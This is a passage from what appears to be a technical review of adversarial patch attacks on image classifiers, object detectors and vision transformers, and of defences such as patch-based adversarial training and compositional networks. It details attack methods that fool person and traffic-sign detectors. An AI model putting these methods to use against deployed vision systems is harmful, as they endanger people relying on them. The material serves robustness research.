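Training the patch on a new image and position at every step removed this fragility. Karmon and colleagues made universal patches for 14 classes and put them in the bottom right corner of 100 new images. When the patches used only normal pixel values, the network chose the attacker's class in 74.1 per cent of cases.

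The patches' success depended heavily on the target class. A "baseball" patch worked on 98 per cent of banana pictures, but a "volcano" patch worked on only 6 per cent. Karmon and colleagues suspect that fine texture is enough to suggest a baseball, while a volcano depends on its overall shape, which is harder to fit into a small square.

They also questioned the theory that a patch fools a network because it is more salient than any real object. They used gradients to change the pixels of patched images until the network gave the original label again, then added up the changes at each pixel. In an image of a killer whale that the network had labelled "baseball", many of the changes were on the whale's body. In two other images, almost none were on the patch.

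This is weaker evidence against salience than it appears, because a gradient only measures the effect of a small change. If a patch pushes some units far beyond their usual values, small changes to it may have almost no effect, even though deleting it would restore the label.

### Searching without gradients

A black-box attacker has to learn from the model's answers. Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *PatchAttack*, used reinforcement learning, in which a small network called an *agent* makes a series of choices and receives a reward for the result. The agent first chose the corners and colours of plain rectangles. For a targeted attack its reward was

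r = ln y′ − area / σ²,

where y′ is the probability the model gives to the attacker's class and σ sets how strongly the reward penalises large rectangles. Choices that earn a high reward become more likely in the next round.

Plain rectangles worked poorly in targeted attacks, so Yang and colleagues added texture. They made 30 textures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes by recording which filters of a VGG19 network respond together, regardless of where in the image they respond. This preserves a texture, such as a leopard's spots, and discards the animal's outline. The agent then chose a texture, which piece of it to use, and where to place that piece in the photograph.

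The table compares three searches against ResNet-50. The first, an older method by Fawzi and Frossard, tries grey rectangles at random. All three untargeted attacks reduced accuracy from 72.8 per cent to 0.4 per cent or less.

| Search | Untargeted: area covered (%) | Untargeted: queries | Targeted: success (%) | Targeted: area covered (%) | Targeted: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, grey rectangles | 18.1 | 10,000 | 23.2 | 71.5 | 50,000 |
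| Agent, coloured rectangles | 5.4 | 9,681 | 25.9 | 18.5 | 28,361 |
| Agent, textured squares | 3.1 | 983 | 99.7 | 10.0 | 8,643 |

A few well-placed rectangles of plain colour, covering about 5 per cent of the image, were enough to make ResNet-50 fail, presumably because they hid the parts it relied on most. Hiding parts of an image rarely produces one particular wrong answer, however, so the targeted attack needed texture that supported the chosen class.

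These attacks depended on two advantages that some attackers won't have. After every query, the model returned its full scores, which are more informative than a label alone. The attacker could also use several separate squares, up to eight in the untargeted attack and ten in the targeted one, whereas many defences assume a single patch.

### Patches that leave the object uncovered

Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, showed that a patch can affect what an object detector finds elsewhere in the image. Brown and colleagues had expected a detector to label a toaster patch as a toaster, with no effect on the rest of the image. Saha's team attacked YOLOv2, a fast detector that processes the whole image at once, with a 100 × 100 pixel patch in the top left corner of a 416 × 416 image.

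The attacker chose one kind of object, such as trains, and optimised the patch to lower the detector's score for "train" wherever the image contained a train. The tests used only images in which no object of that kind overlapped the patch. Saha and colleagues also ignored false detections at the patch, so the patch could not lower the result just by adding a fake object in the corner.

| Content of the corner | Mean average precision (%) |
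|---|---|
| Original image | 76.0 |
| White square | 76.3 |
| Random noise | 76.2 |
| An ordinary object from another scene | 75.9 |
| Patch optimised for that image | 55.4 |

Precision for trains fell from 83.3 to 48.0 per cent, but for dining tables only from 76.3 to 71.3. Universal patches, each made for one kind of object and tested on new images, lowered the average almost as much, from 76.9 to 56.2 per cent. On street scenes from the KITTI driving dataset, a universal patch in the same corner lowered precision for cars from 59.0 to 31.8 per cent, although the cars were usually on the ground and far from the patch.

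Saha and colleagues tested a possible defence that limits the detector's use of context. They trained a version of YOLOv2 with 1 × 1 filters in its later layers. These filters don't combine neighbouring positions, so the receptive fields stop growing. The universal patches had no measurable effect on this version, which suggests that they had been acting through large receptive fields. However, it scored only 59.6 per cent on clean images, compared with 76.9 per cent for the original. Saha and colleagues don't recommend this defence, because the smaller filters reduce the network's capacity and the smaller receptive fields make large objects harder to detect.

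### Comparison with crowding

Like a flanker, a corner patch sits beside the target and disrupts its recognition without covering any of it. In both cases, the network combines features from different parts of the image before separating the objects. In Saha and colleagues' table, an ordinary object, which is comparable to a distant flanker, lowered precision by only 0.1 points, while an optimised pattern of the same size in the same place lowered it by 20.6 points. A detector can therefore be almost unaffected by ordinary distractors and still be very vulnerable to a patch.

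Distance from the object also matters less for adversarial patches than for flankers. Flankers usually do less harm as they move away from the target, although in the SimpleNet of Lonnqvist and colleagues they interfered from almost anywhere. Karmon and colleagues tested each of their 14 universal patches on 100 images, placing it at every second pixel. On average, the network gave the attacker's class at least 90 per cent confidence at 83 per cent of positions and stopped predicting the original label at 97 per cent. Some of these positions covered the object, and the patches used pixel values outside the normal range, so the figures are higher than they would be for a realistic patch. Even so, there is little sign of the limited zone of interference that defines crowding.

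Flanking letters and adversarial patches also cause different errors. Networks confused by a flanking letter almost never reported that letter. A targeted patch makes the network report a specific class, and Saha and colleagues' patches lowered the scores for one kind of object.

A likely reason for these differences is that optimised patches can produce stronger responses than ordinary objects. The influence of an ordinary object's responses fades towards the edge of a receptive field, but optimisation can find patterns whose responses are strong enough to matter even there. Neither experiment measured this directly. A better test would place flankers and optimised patches at the same series of distances from the same targets.

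### The position of the patch

Kimhi and colleagues built the 2025 benchmark PatchMap to measure the effect of a patch's position separately from that of its pattern. They pasted ten ready-made patches into ImageNet validation images without changing the patterns. They tested each patch at widths of 50, 25 and 10 pixels, in positions 2 pixels apart, and recorded ResNet-50's prediction and confidence for each position.

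This gives a grid of 112 × 112, or 12,544, positions. Testing every patch at every size and position on all 50,000 images would take about 19 billion network runs. Kimhi and colleagues report between 100 and 150 million, less than 1 per cent of that. They left out positions where the patch would extend beyond the image, but that explains only a small part of the gap. PatchMap is still far larger than earlier studies of patch position, but its first version can't be as exhaustive as described.

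Small patches were often effective at their best positions. A "plate" patch 50 pixels wide had at least one successful position in 84 per cent of the images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. At 10 pixels wide, the patch covered only 0.2 per cent of the image but still had a successful position in 69 per cent of those images. An attacker might need thousands of queries per image to find such a position by trial and error.

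Segmentation gives a much cheaper guess. Kimhi and colleagues ran a segmentation network, DeepLab-v3+, and gave each pixel the score

S = 1 − (probability that the pixel is background).

They slid the patch over this map and chose the position where it covered the highest total score. The method needs no queries to the classifier under attack.

They put the average gain over random placement at 8 percentage points, but in their table the 50-pixel plate patch gains only 6 to 7 points on the four ordinarily trained classifiers. Two other patches of the same size gained 4 or 5 points. These gains are small compared with what better positions could give. On ResNet-50, the plate patch reached 46 per cent with segmentation, far below the 84 per cent it reached at the best position for each image. The object's location is evidently only a rough guide to the network's weak points. Part of the shortfall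 may come from the segmentation network, which was trained to recognise far fewer kinds of object than ImageNet contains.

An attacker can also learn good positions from a different model. In *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches*, Wei, Ruan and colleagues (2023) used stickers with a fixed design and optimised only their placement on a face, so the stickers are distractors. The researchers tried a grid of positions on 100 face photographs with several face-recognition models. The successful positions formed clusters, and the clusters for different models partly overlapped.

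The attack uses this overlap to reduce the number of queries. A network learns the likely regions on a model the attacker controls and represents them as several overlapping Gaussian curves. The attacker then starts the search on the unknown model from those regions. A black-box attacker may therefore need far fewer queries than a full search of the grid would take.

### How a patch captures attention

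In a vision transformer, a patch can work by making other tokens give it most of their attention. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, designed an attack around this. It replaces one 16 × 16 square, or 1 of the 196 tokens in a small transformer such as DeiT-S:

1. The attacker adds up the attention that each token receives from all the others in the fifth layer and chooses the square with the highest total.
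2. The attacker changes that square's pixels to increase J = J_class + α · J_attention. The first term is the classifier's error, and the second is the attention the square receives, summed over the layers. The constant α, set to 0.002, controls the balance.
3. If the two terms call for opposite changes, the attacker removes the part of the attention update that would reduce the classification error.

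This attack reduced the accuracy of DeiT-B, a larger transformer, to 19.0 per cent. Using only the classification error as the objective reduced it to 22.1 per cent, so most of the drop came from that objective. Targeting attention as well lowered accuracy by about 3 more points.

Lovisotto and colleagues argue that attacks like this still underestimate how vulnerable transformers are to patches. A patch can affect a token's output through the values or through the attention weights. In several trained transformers, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values, so an attack that follows gradients works mostly on the values.

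Softmax makes the gradient small when a token receives little attention. If a token has an attention weight of 0.001, raising its score by 1 increases the weight only to about 0.003, while raising the score by 10 increases it to about 0.96. Fu and colleagues measure attention after softmax, so the first steps of their attack produce almost no improvement. Lovisotto and colleagues instead optimise the scores before softmax, which are products of queries and keys, so equal increases in score improve the objective equally.

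Adversarial patches covering 0.5 per cent of the image, about one token, reduced the robust accuracy of some vision transformers to as low as zero. Adversarial patches also reduced the mean average precision of DETR, a transformer-based object detector, to below 3 per cent. Both results assume a white-box attacker and a fixed patch position.

Much of this weakness appears to develop during training. In a simplified calculation, capturing attention became easier when the matrices that produce queries and keys had larger weights. One measure of their size, the largest factor by which their product can stretch a vector, was 0.8 in the first layer of ViT-B with random initial weights and 61 after training. Long feature vectors and inputs with an average far from zero also helped the attacker, and trained transformers usually have both.

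### Convolutional networks and transformers compared

Several studies from 2021 concluded that transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks. Fu et al. cite three of them (Bhojanapalli et al., Aldahdooh et al. and Shao et al.). The usual explanation was that attention uses information from the whole image, so a small local disturbance has less effect.

Fu and colleagues got the same result with standard attacks that spread noise over the whole image. DeiT-S was 18.7 points more accurate than ResNet-50 under one of these attacks. They then confined the changes to small squares and varied how many pixels the attacker could change and by how much. The table shows robust accuracy on 2,500 ImageNet images.

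| What the attacker may change | DeiT-S (%) | ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One whole square, without limit | 6.3 | 24.0 |
| One whole square, each pixel by up to half the brightness range | 14.5 | 24.6 |
| One whole square, each pixel by up to 3% of the range | 66.8 | 51.2 |
| 0.4% of the image's pixels, all in one square | 16.6 | 26.5 |
| 0.05% of the image's pixels, all in one square | 69.0 | 57.0 |
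| 0.4% of the image's pixels, in any squares | 6.8 | 0.4 |

The transformer was more robust than the convolutional network to weak or scattered changes, but less robust to strong changes packed into one square. An adversarial patch is a strong change packed into one area, so the early results don't apply to it. The transformer's disadvantage was smaller for larger networks. With classification error alone as the objective, DeiT-B scored 22.1 per cent and ResNet-152 scored 22.6.

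A recent comparison seems to contradict this. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested ten classifiers on patches from ImageNet-Patch, the collection used in PatchMap. Accuracy fell only slightly for two transformers, from 85.1 to 82.7 per cent for ViT-B/16 and from 85.7 to 83.7 per cent for Swin-Tiny. It fell much more for ResNet-50, from 82.7 to 60.9 per cent, and for VGG-16, from 78.3 to 46.5 per cent.

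These patches had been optimised against three convolutional networks, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, so the test measured *transfer*, meaning how well a patch made for one network works on another. ResNet-18, which the patches had targeted, fell to 29.8 per cent. The results are encouraging for transformers facing ready-made patches of this kind, but they don't show how a transformer would do against a patch made for it.

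Kumar and Agarwal also added ordinary image noise to the patched pictures. With one type, ViT-B/16 fell to 62.8 per cent and ResNet-50 to 12.5. The comparison has no results for noise without patches, so it can't show whether the noise made the patches more effective or caused errors of its own.

Training matters as well. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, attacked four transformers of the same basic design, ViT-B/16, after adapting each to tell pictures of people from other pictures. The attack success rate was:

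- 40.0 per cent for a model pre-trained on labelled images from ImageNet-21k
- 66.4 per cent for a model that Cools and colleagues describe as pre-trained on the smaller ImageNet-1k
- 99.97 per cent for DINO, which was pre-trained without labels
- 65.2 per cent for DINOv3, a later model in the same series.

Cools and colleagues suggest that larger and more varied training data make a model more robust. The gap between the first two models is consistent with this, but the attacks on them also differed in length, running for 3,024 steps on the first and 4,015 on the second. Cools and colleagues also present the results as evidence that patches transfer from convolutional networks to transformers. The attack method came from earlier work on convolutional detectors, but they appear to have optimised the patches separately for each transformer.

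When Gu, Tresp and Qin trained DeiT-small, a transformer, and ResNet-50 in the same way, one optimised square patch still caused about twice as many errors in DeiT-small, so differences in training don't explain every gap between the two architectures. The evidence that transformers are more vulnerable to a strong patch is fairly good for small models and white-box attacks. It is much weaker for large models, because Fu and colleagues found only a small gap and Cools and colleagues found that pre-training made a large difference.

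### What a successful or failed attack proves

In Fu and colleagues' tests, a poorly designed attack made DeiT-B look more robust than it was. When they added the attention term to the objective without resolving its conflicts with the classification term, DeiT-B kept 63.5 per cent accuracy with one square under attack. Resolving the conflicts reduced this to 19.0 per cent. The model, the number of squares and the attacker's access were the same in both tests, so the higher figure reflected a poor search. ViT-B/16's 82.7 per cent under transferred patches could also be misleading, because nobody in that test searched for a patch against ViT-B/16 itself.

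A successful attack shows that the model has a weakness, but it doesn't prove that the optimised pattern caused the error, because a large patch may hide the object. Saha and colleagues ruled this out by keeping the patch off the target and testing white, noisy and ordinary squares in the same corner. Cools and colleagues placed patches covering 30 to 60 per cent of the image at random on pictures cropped closely around a person, and did not test a plain or random patch for comparison. Their 99.97 per cent result shows that DINO fails on those pictures, but some of those failures might also have occurred with a blank square.

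## Adversarial training on patches

When an attack finds a patch that fools the network, the patched image can be used as a training example, because the trainer already knows its correct label. But training on it changes the network, so the trainer has to keep searching for new patches.

### The objective and one training step

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, let the attacker choose both the content and the position of the patch. With z for the content and m for the mask, as before, they look for network parameters w that solve

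min_w { E[max_{m,z} L(f((1 − m) · x + m · z; w), y)] + E[L(f(x; w), y)] }.

Here f(x; w) is the network's output for image x, y is the correct label, L measures the error, and E is the average over the training images. In the inner maximum, the attacker picks the z and m that most increase the current network's error. The patch has a fixed size and shape, so choosing m means choosing a position. In the outer minimum, the trainer adjusts w. The last term is the error on clean images, which keeps training from lowering accuracy on them.

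Finding the exact inner maximum is infeasible for a real network, so the trainer approximates it with a short attack. The network never trains on the harmful patches this attack misses, so adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness.

Rao and colleagues worked with images of 32 × 32 pixels in batches of 100. In their most thorough version, one training step goes as follows:

1. The trainer leaves 50 images clean. On each of the other 50, it places an 8 × 8 square of random colours, avoiding the central 10 × 10 pixels so that the patch does not hide the object.
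2. The network labels the patched images. The gradient shows how to change each patch pixel to increase the error, and the attack moves each pixel a small, fixed amount in that direction.
3. The attack tries shifting each patch 2 pixels up, down, left and right, and makes the shift that increases the error most, if any does.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat 25 times while w stays the same. The attack keeps the most harmful patch it found for each image.
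5. The trainer updates w once to reduce the error on all 100 images.

Ordinary training needs only the last step. The attack adds about 125 forward passes through the network, five for each of the 25 rounds.

### Why training on faint noise may not help

Most early adversarial training used faint noise over the whole image, typically changing each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. The network learns to keep its answer when many features change slightly, but a patch can turn black pixels white and push a few features far beyond the values they reached in training. In the earlier 14 × 14 grid example, noise training could reduce the amount faint noise adds to each of the 196 cells, but a patch cell could still score 30.

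In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested this on photographs of ten people's faces and on 16 kinds of US traffic sign. They compared ordinary training, training on noise of up to 16 levels, and training on optimised rectangles. The attacks used universal patches of different sizes at random positions.

| Images and training | No patch (%) | Patch covers 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
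|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 99.3 | 80.7 | 41.2 | 19.4 | 9.8 | 5.8 |
| Faces, noise | 94.2 | 48.3 | 34.4 | 28.9 | 23.5 | 19.0 |
| Faces, rectangles | 99.3 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 81.2 | 24.2 |
| Signs, ordinary | 98.4 | 75.9 | 58.6 | 40.7 | 33.1 | 22.5 |
| Signs, noise | 96.8 | 86.9 | 70.2 | 66.1 | 51.1 | 40.8 |
| Signs, rectangles | 94.7 | 90.7 | 88.4 | 81.8 | 72.3 | 58.7 |

On faces, noise training made the network much less accurate under the smallest patches, but it helped against patches covering 15 per cent of the image or more. On signs, it helped at every patch size, though always less than training on rectangles.

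The noise training did help the face network resist noise. Under noise of up to 8 levels, the noise-trained network was right on 73.6 per cent of images, while the ordinary one was right on none. The noise-trained network's weakness against patches therefore came from the difference between the two attacks, not from a failure of the training.

### Early patch training

Wu and colleagues call their training attack a *rectangular occlusion attack*. Optimising a pattern at every position would take too long, so the attack first slides a plain grey rectangle over the image and finds where it causes the largest error. It tries every fifth pixel on faces and every second pixel on signs. It then optimises the pattern inside the rectangle at that position. A faster version uses the gradient to shortlist 30 positions on a face or 10 on a sign before trying the grey rectangle. Both versions favour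 positions where covering the image causes errors, but an optimised pattern might cause larger errors elsewhere.

They also attacked stop signs with several small stickers. On only 40 test images, accuracy after 1,000 steps of optimisation was 25 per cent with ordinary training, 42.5 per cent with noise training and 90.5 per cent with rectangle training. Rectangle training lowered clean accuracy on all the signs from 98.7 to 92.5 per cent. The faster search gave higher clean accuracy (95.8 per cent) but less protection against the stickers (84 per cent).

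Rao and colleagues tested several ways of choosing the patch's position on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. In their final attack, they designed a separate patch for each image and searched for its position, starting from scratch in each of 33 attempts. They counted an image as an error if any attempt fooled the model.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean (%) | CIFAR-10, attacked (%) | GTSRB, clean (%) | GTSRB, attacked (%) |
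|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.3 | 0.0 | 97.3 | 1.2 |
| Squares of random colours | 90.9 | 0.1 | 98.0 | 20.1 |
| Patches at one fixed position | 89.9 | 14.9 | 97.9 | 6.1 |
| Patches at random positions | 90.9 | 36.7 | 97.9 | 83.6 |
| Position search, one direction per round | 91.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 | 89.6 |
| Position search, four directions per round | 91.2 | 54.9 | 97.3 | 89.4 |

Training on patches barely affected accuracy on clean images, whereas training on noise usually lowers it. Rao and colleagues suggest that patched images are so different from clean ones that learning to handle them does not interfere with performance on clean ones.

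The position search used more computation to achieve its gains in the table. When each method was limited to 50 forward passes per attack, random positions gave 64.3 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 43.5 per cent for the four-direction search, which had only 10 rounds left for improving the pattern. On GTSRB, searching in one direction per round was still better than random positions, at 89.6 against 80.0 per cent. There is no general rule for whether extra computation should go into the position or the pattern.

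These figures also depend on how many rounds the test attack runs. The CIFAR-10 network trained with patches at random positions classified 83.6 per cent of images correctly under a 10-round attack, which is about as long as the one used in training, but only 42.8 per cent under a 1,000-round attack. Testing with only the shorter attack would have made the network look almost twice as robust.

### Training against universal patches

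A universal patch has to work on many images, so finding a good one takes much longer than attacking a single image. How well a patch works also depends on the network's parameters, which change at every training step. In *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021) store 1,000 patches and improve them as the network learns, so they don't have to start over.

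Each stored patch begins as a shrunken training image and has its own target class. For each new training image, the method draws five random combinations of a stored patch and a position, and keeps the one that causes the largest error. It improves that patch in five steps and trains the network on the result. The stored patch Ξ then moves a quarter of the way towards the improved patch ξ:

Ξ ← 0.75 Ξ + 0.25 ξ.

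The small move preserves the changes made to the patch for earlier images, so the patch does not become specialised for the latest image. Using different target classes makes the 1,000 patches less likely to all exploit the same weakness.

Metzen and colleagues tested this on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 pixel images. The patches covered 14 per cent of the image and could lie over the object. With ordinary training, accuracy was 55 per cent on clean images and 2 per cent under the strongest of four attacks, compared with 59 and 53 per cent with meta adversarial training. For a traffic-light detector, a patch covering 0.45 per cent of the image reduced mean average precision from 41 to 9 per cent after ordinary training, but only to 38 per cent after the best version of meta training. Meta adversarial training on Tiny ImageNet took about two days on one graphics processor,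 compared with 11 hours for ordinary training.

Training on a fresh patch for each image, without storing any, gave only 6 per cent in the same Tiny ImageNet test. Rao and colleagues had found that such training protects against universal patches. In their CIFAR-10 test, with patches meant to make the model predict one chosen class, it raised accuracy from 25.2 to 90.9 per cent. The results do not directly conflict, because Metzen and colleagues used larger patches, ran only 5 rounds of attack per training step instead of 25, and tested with a wider range of attacks.

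### PBCAT and clothing textures

An object detector may have to find many objects in one image, and each could carry a patch. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, estimate that applying the position search of Rao and colleagues to every object would multiply the computation by the number of objects. With ten objects, 25 rounds and four directions, each training step would need 1,250 passes. Attackers can also cover a person's clothes with an optimised *texture*, which affects a much larger area than a patch.

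PBCAT, short for Patch-Based Composite Adversarial Training, combines small patches with faint noise:

- For about half of the objects, it chooses a square at a random position near the centre of the object's box. The side is 28 per cent of the box's diagonal, or 63 pixels for a box of 100 × 200.
- It divides the square into 64 parts and keeps the 32 where the gradient is strongest, since changes there should affect the error most.
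- It changes the pixels in those parts by up to 64 of 255 levels, so the object usually remains partly visible.
- It adds noise of up to 4 levels to every pixel of the image.

The noise covers the whole object, as a texture would, but does not hide it. Just enlarging the patches did not work. In a version with 16 parts per square, doubling each square's side length lowered precision from 78.3 to 63.4 per cent under patch attacks and from 50.8 to 24.6 per cent under one of the textures. Li and colleagues suspect that large patches destroy too much of the object for the network to learn from.

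They trained Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on photographs of 80 kinds of object and tested how well it found people. The attacks had full access to each defended model:

- *AdvPatch* puts an optimised patch on each person in a photograph.
- *AdvTexture* covers the clothes of a computer-rendered person with a repeating pattern.
- *AdvCaT* does the same with a pattern that resembles ordinary camouflage.

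The table gives average precision, counting a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half. PBCAT's training included neither texture.

| Training or defence | AdvPatch (%) | AdvTexture (%) | AdvCaT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Jedi, which removes suspected patches | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| FNC, which limits unusually strong features | 53.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
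| Noise training (earlier method) | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT improved on the best earlier defence by 13.2 points under AdvPatch, 29.7 under AdvTexture and 16.8 under AdvCaT. Its precision on the clean photographs was 95.4 per cent, below the undefended detector's 96.2. On the clean rendered scenes it was 92.5 per cent, above the undefended detector's 86.4.

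Training on patches alone gave no protection, even against patches. Adding square patches to noise training helped under AdvPatch but gave lower precision on both textures than the earlier noise training. Choosing the most sensitive parts of each square made up for this loss. When Li and colleagues chose the parts at random, precision under AdvTexture was only 14.2 per cent.

Small changes in the settings had large effects. Keeping 70 per cent of the parts instead of 50 lowered precision under AdvTexture from 60.2 to 19.0 per cent. Li and colleagues compared settings on the attacks they used for their main results, so the chosen settings may suit these attacks better than others. The paper's tables are also slightly inconsistent, as two of them list PBCAT's precision under AdvTexture as 63.3 per cent rather than 60.2.

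PBCAT saves computation by using a single backward pass to update both the network's parameters and the patch and noise. It trains on each batch several times in a row, so the attack improves without separate passes. Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 34 hours for the earlier noise training. Those hours exclude the starting network's adversarial pretraining on ImageNet. Li and colleagues consider this pretraining essential, and left out the YOLO detectors because no network pretrained this way was available for them.

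### Transformers and large pretrained models

Li and colleagues also trained DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector. Under AdvPatch, its precision was 2.4 per cent with ordinary training, 23.5 per cent with noise training and 56.3 per cent with PBCAT. FCOS, a convolutional detector, gained much less from PBCAT, rising from 53.9 per cent with ordinary training to 58.0 per cent. Noise training lowered FCOS's precision to 29.9 per cent, so robustness to noise again did not protect against a patch.

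Training a whole vision-language-action model on patches would take a lot of compute. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a way to retrain only the image encoder. One part of the objective pulls the encoder's features for a patched image towards the original encoder's features for the clean image. The other part keeps the features of clean images close to their original values. The large language model that receives these features therefore needs no retraining. The method also starts a new patch at regular intervals so that the encoder does not adapt to just one.

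This objective compares features, not the robot's movements, so it could penalize two feature errors of the same size equally even if only one makes the robot pick up the wrong object.

### Generalisation to other patches

On GTSRB, the network that Rao and colleagues trained with patches at one fixed position was right on 97.0 per cent of images when the test patch was in the same place, but on only 14.4 per cent when it was elsewhere. Training on unoptimised squares of random colours gave 30.8 per cent in the second case because those squares had appeared in many places. Volokitin and colleagues similarly found that training with flankers helped only at the trained spacing, but their networks had trained at a single spacing. Patch training at random positions did carry over to new positions.

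Wei and colleagues go further and train against a distribution of harmful positions for their fixed-design stickers. The attacker looks for a distribution p(θ) over positions and rotations θ that maximises

E[L − λ log p(θ)].

L is the network's error, the second term rewards spread-out distributions, and λ sets that term's weight. Without that term, the attacker could settle on one position, and the network might learn to resist the sticker only there. Wei and colleagues report that training this way made face-recognition models much more robust to stickers with optimised positions. Those stickers are distractors, so the result does not show that the method protects against adversarial patches.

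Adversarial training may not protect a network against patches much larger than those used in training. Wu and colleagues trained a face network on images with adversarial rectangles covering about 10 per cent of the image. It remained accurate when patches covered about 15 per cent, but its accuracy fell to 24.2 per cent when they covered a quarter. Training on squares of nearly the same area raised accuracy against the quarter-image patches to 44.1 per cent. A blank patch would probably cause part of the loss too, because covering a quarter of the image can hide much of a face.

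The stop-sign attack used several stickers, although the network had trained on one rectangle at a time. Wu and colleagues also attacked face images with optimised eyeglass frames, which cover 6.5 per cent of the image, and rectangle training again protected much better than noise training. Because these attacks changed the position of the patches as well as their number or shape, they do not isolate the effect of, for example, adding a second patch.

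Metzen and colleagues tested an older method that trains against a single universal patch and updates it throughout training. Accuracy was 41 per cent when the attacker's search began from random colours, but 9 per cent when it began from a piece of a photograph. The network had learned to resist the kind of patch that the attack used in training usually found. Storing 1,000 patches only partly solved this problem. When all of them began as random colours, accuracy was 56 per cent against attacks that began the same way, 32 per cent against those that began from photographs, and 26 per cent against smooth patches without fine detail. Starting the stored patches from training images left the first figure at 56 per cent and raised the other two to 55 and 53 per cent.

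Li and colleagues tested textures that differed even more from the training patches, and how well PBCAT worked against them depended on the detector. DN-DETR's precision was 56.8 per cent under the camouflage pattern and 16.8 per cent under the repeating one. FCOS's was 26.0 per cent under the camouflage pattern and 55.1 per cent under the repeating one.

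## Part-based recognition compared with adversarial training

Adversarial training protects best against patches that resemble the ones used in training. A network might depend less on those training patches if it could detect patterns that do not belong to the object and exclude them from its decision. *Compositional networks* do this for ordinary *occlusion*, where something in the scene hides part of the target. In *Robustness Out of the Box*, Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) compared compositional networks with adversarially trained networks under the same patch attacks.

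### How a compositional network classifies

Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, kept the convolutional layers of an ordinary network and replaced its final classification layers with a model of where the parts of each class usually appear. The network processes an image in four steps:

1. The convolutional layers produce a grid of feature vectors, and the network scales each vector f to length 1.
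2. It compares each vector with a list of typical patterns μₖ, which come from clustering the features of all the training images. Vectors close to the same pattern usually come from pieces of image that look alike.
3. A class model gives the probability of finding such a vector at position p in an image of class y. It has a weight α for every pattern at every position, so the model for "car" expects tyres near the bottom.
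4. An *outlier model* gives a second probability for the same vector. Its weights come from photographs that contain none of the objects, and they are the same at every position and for every class.

The probability in step 3 is

P(f | p, y) = Σₖ α_{p,k,y} · exp(σ μₖ · f) / Z,

where σ sets how close a match has to be, Z is a constant, and the weights at each position add up to 1. Let E be the logarithm of this probability and O the logarithm of the outlier model's probability. At each position, the network counts whichever is higher, so the score of class y is

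S_y = Σ_p max(E_{p,y}, O_p).

At positions where the outlier model fits better than every class model, it adds the same amount to every class's score, so those positions don't affect the decision. Each class also has several layouts for different viewpoints, and the network uses the highest-scoring one.

Suppose an image of a car has ten positions. The car model scores −1 at each, the bus model −2 and the outlier model −3. An attacker covers three positions with a pattern that fits the bus model badly (−4) and the car model even worse (−9).

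| Situation | Car | Bus | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | −10 | −20 | car |
| Patch on three positions, no outlier model | −34 | −26 | bus |
| Same patch, with the outlier model | −16 | −23 | car |
| Three positions that match a bus as well as possible (−1 each) | −16 | −17 | car |
| Four such positions | −18 | −16 | bus |

The last row shows that a patch can still mislead the model if it resembles the parts of a bus, arranged as they are on a bus. A few extreme values aren't enough, because scaling the vectors to length 1 limits the score at every position, much as the cap of 5 did in the 14 × 14 grid example.

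The network learns this from class labels and needs no images of occluded objects. A longer journal paper, also called *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), reports that discarding occluders works best when the features are also trained to tolerate occlusion.

### Patch attacks on photographs of objects

Cosgrove and colleagues tested VGG16 with ordinary training, with patch training based on Rao and colleagues' code, and as the feature extractor of a compositional network never trained on patches. The test images came from PASCAL3D+, a collection of object photographs.

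Both attacks were black-box. One pasted textured squares, using the method of Yang and colleagues. The other, Sparse-RS, searched at random for a position and pixel values that fooled the model. The patches covered at most 10 per cent of the image in total. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | One textured patch (%) | Four textured patches (%) | Sparse-RS, one patch (%) |
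|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, untargeted | 98.8 | 91.6 | 95.4 | 99.6 |
| VGG16 with patch training, untargeted | 96.0 | 34.2 | 79.5 | 75.4 |
| Compositional, untargeted | 98.2 | 7.8 | 24.9 | 18.0 |
| VGG16, targeted | 98.8 | 52.6 | 88.0 | 84.7 |
| VGG16 with patch training, targeted | 96.0 | 8.6 | 53.3 | 33.5 |
| Compositional, targeted | 98.2 | 2.4 | 8.2 | 5.8 |

Under the untargeted Sparse-RS attack, the compositional network still classified about 81 per cent of all images correctly, compared with 24 per cent for the adversarially trained network and less than 1 per cent for plain VGG16. It also lost less clean accuracy than the adversarially trained network did.

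Dividing the same total area among more patches made the texture attack much more effective against the adversarially trained network. Its success rate rose from 34.2 per cent with one patch to 95.7 per cent with eight, slightly above the 94.1 per cent for plain VGG16. The training method of Rao and colleagues puts one patch in each image, so the network had probably learned to tolerate a single patch. The compositional network also did worse with more patches, but the eight-patch attack succeeded on only 49.2 per cent of images.

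Larger patches weakened both defences. When the patches could cover half the image, the texture attack succeeded on 96.1 per cent of images against the adversarially trained network and 71.8 per cent against the compositional one.

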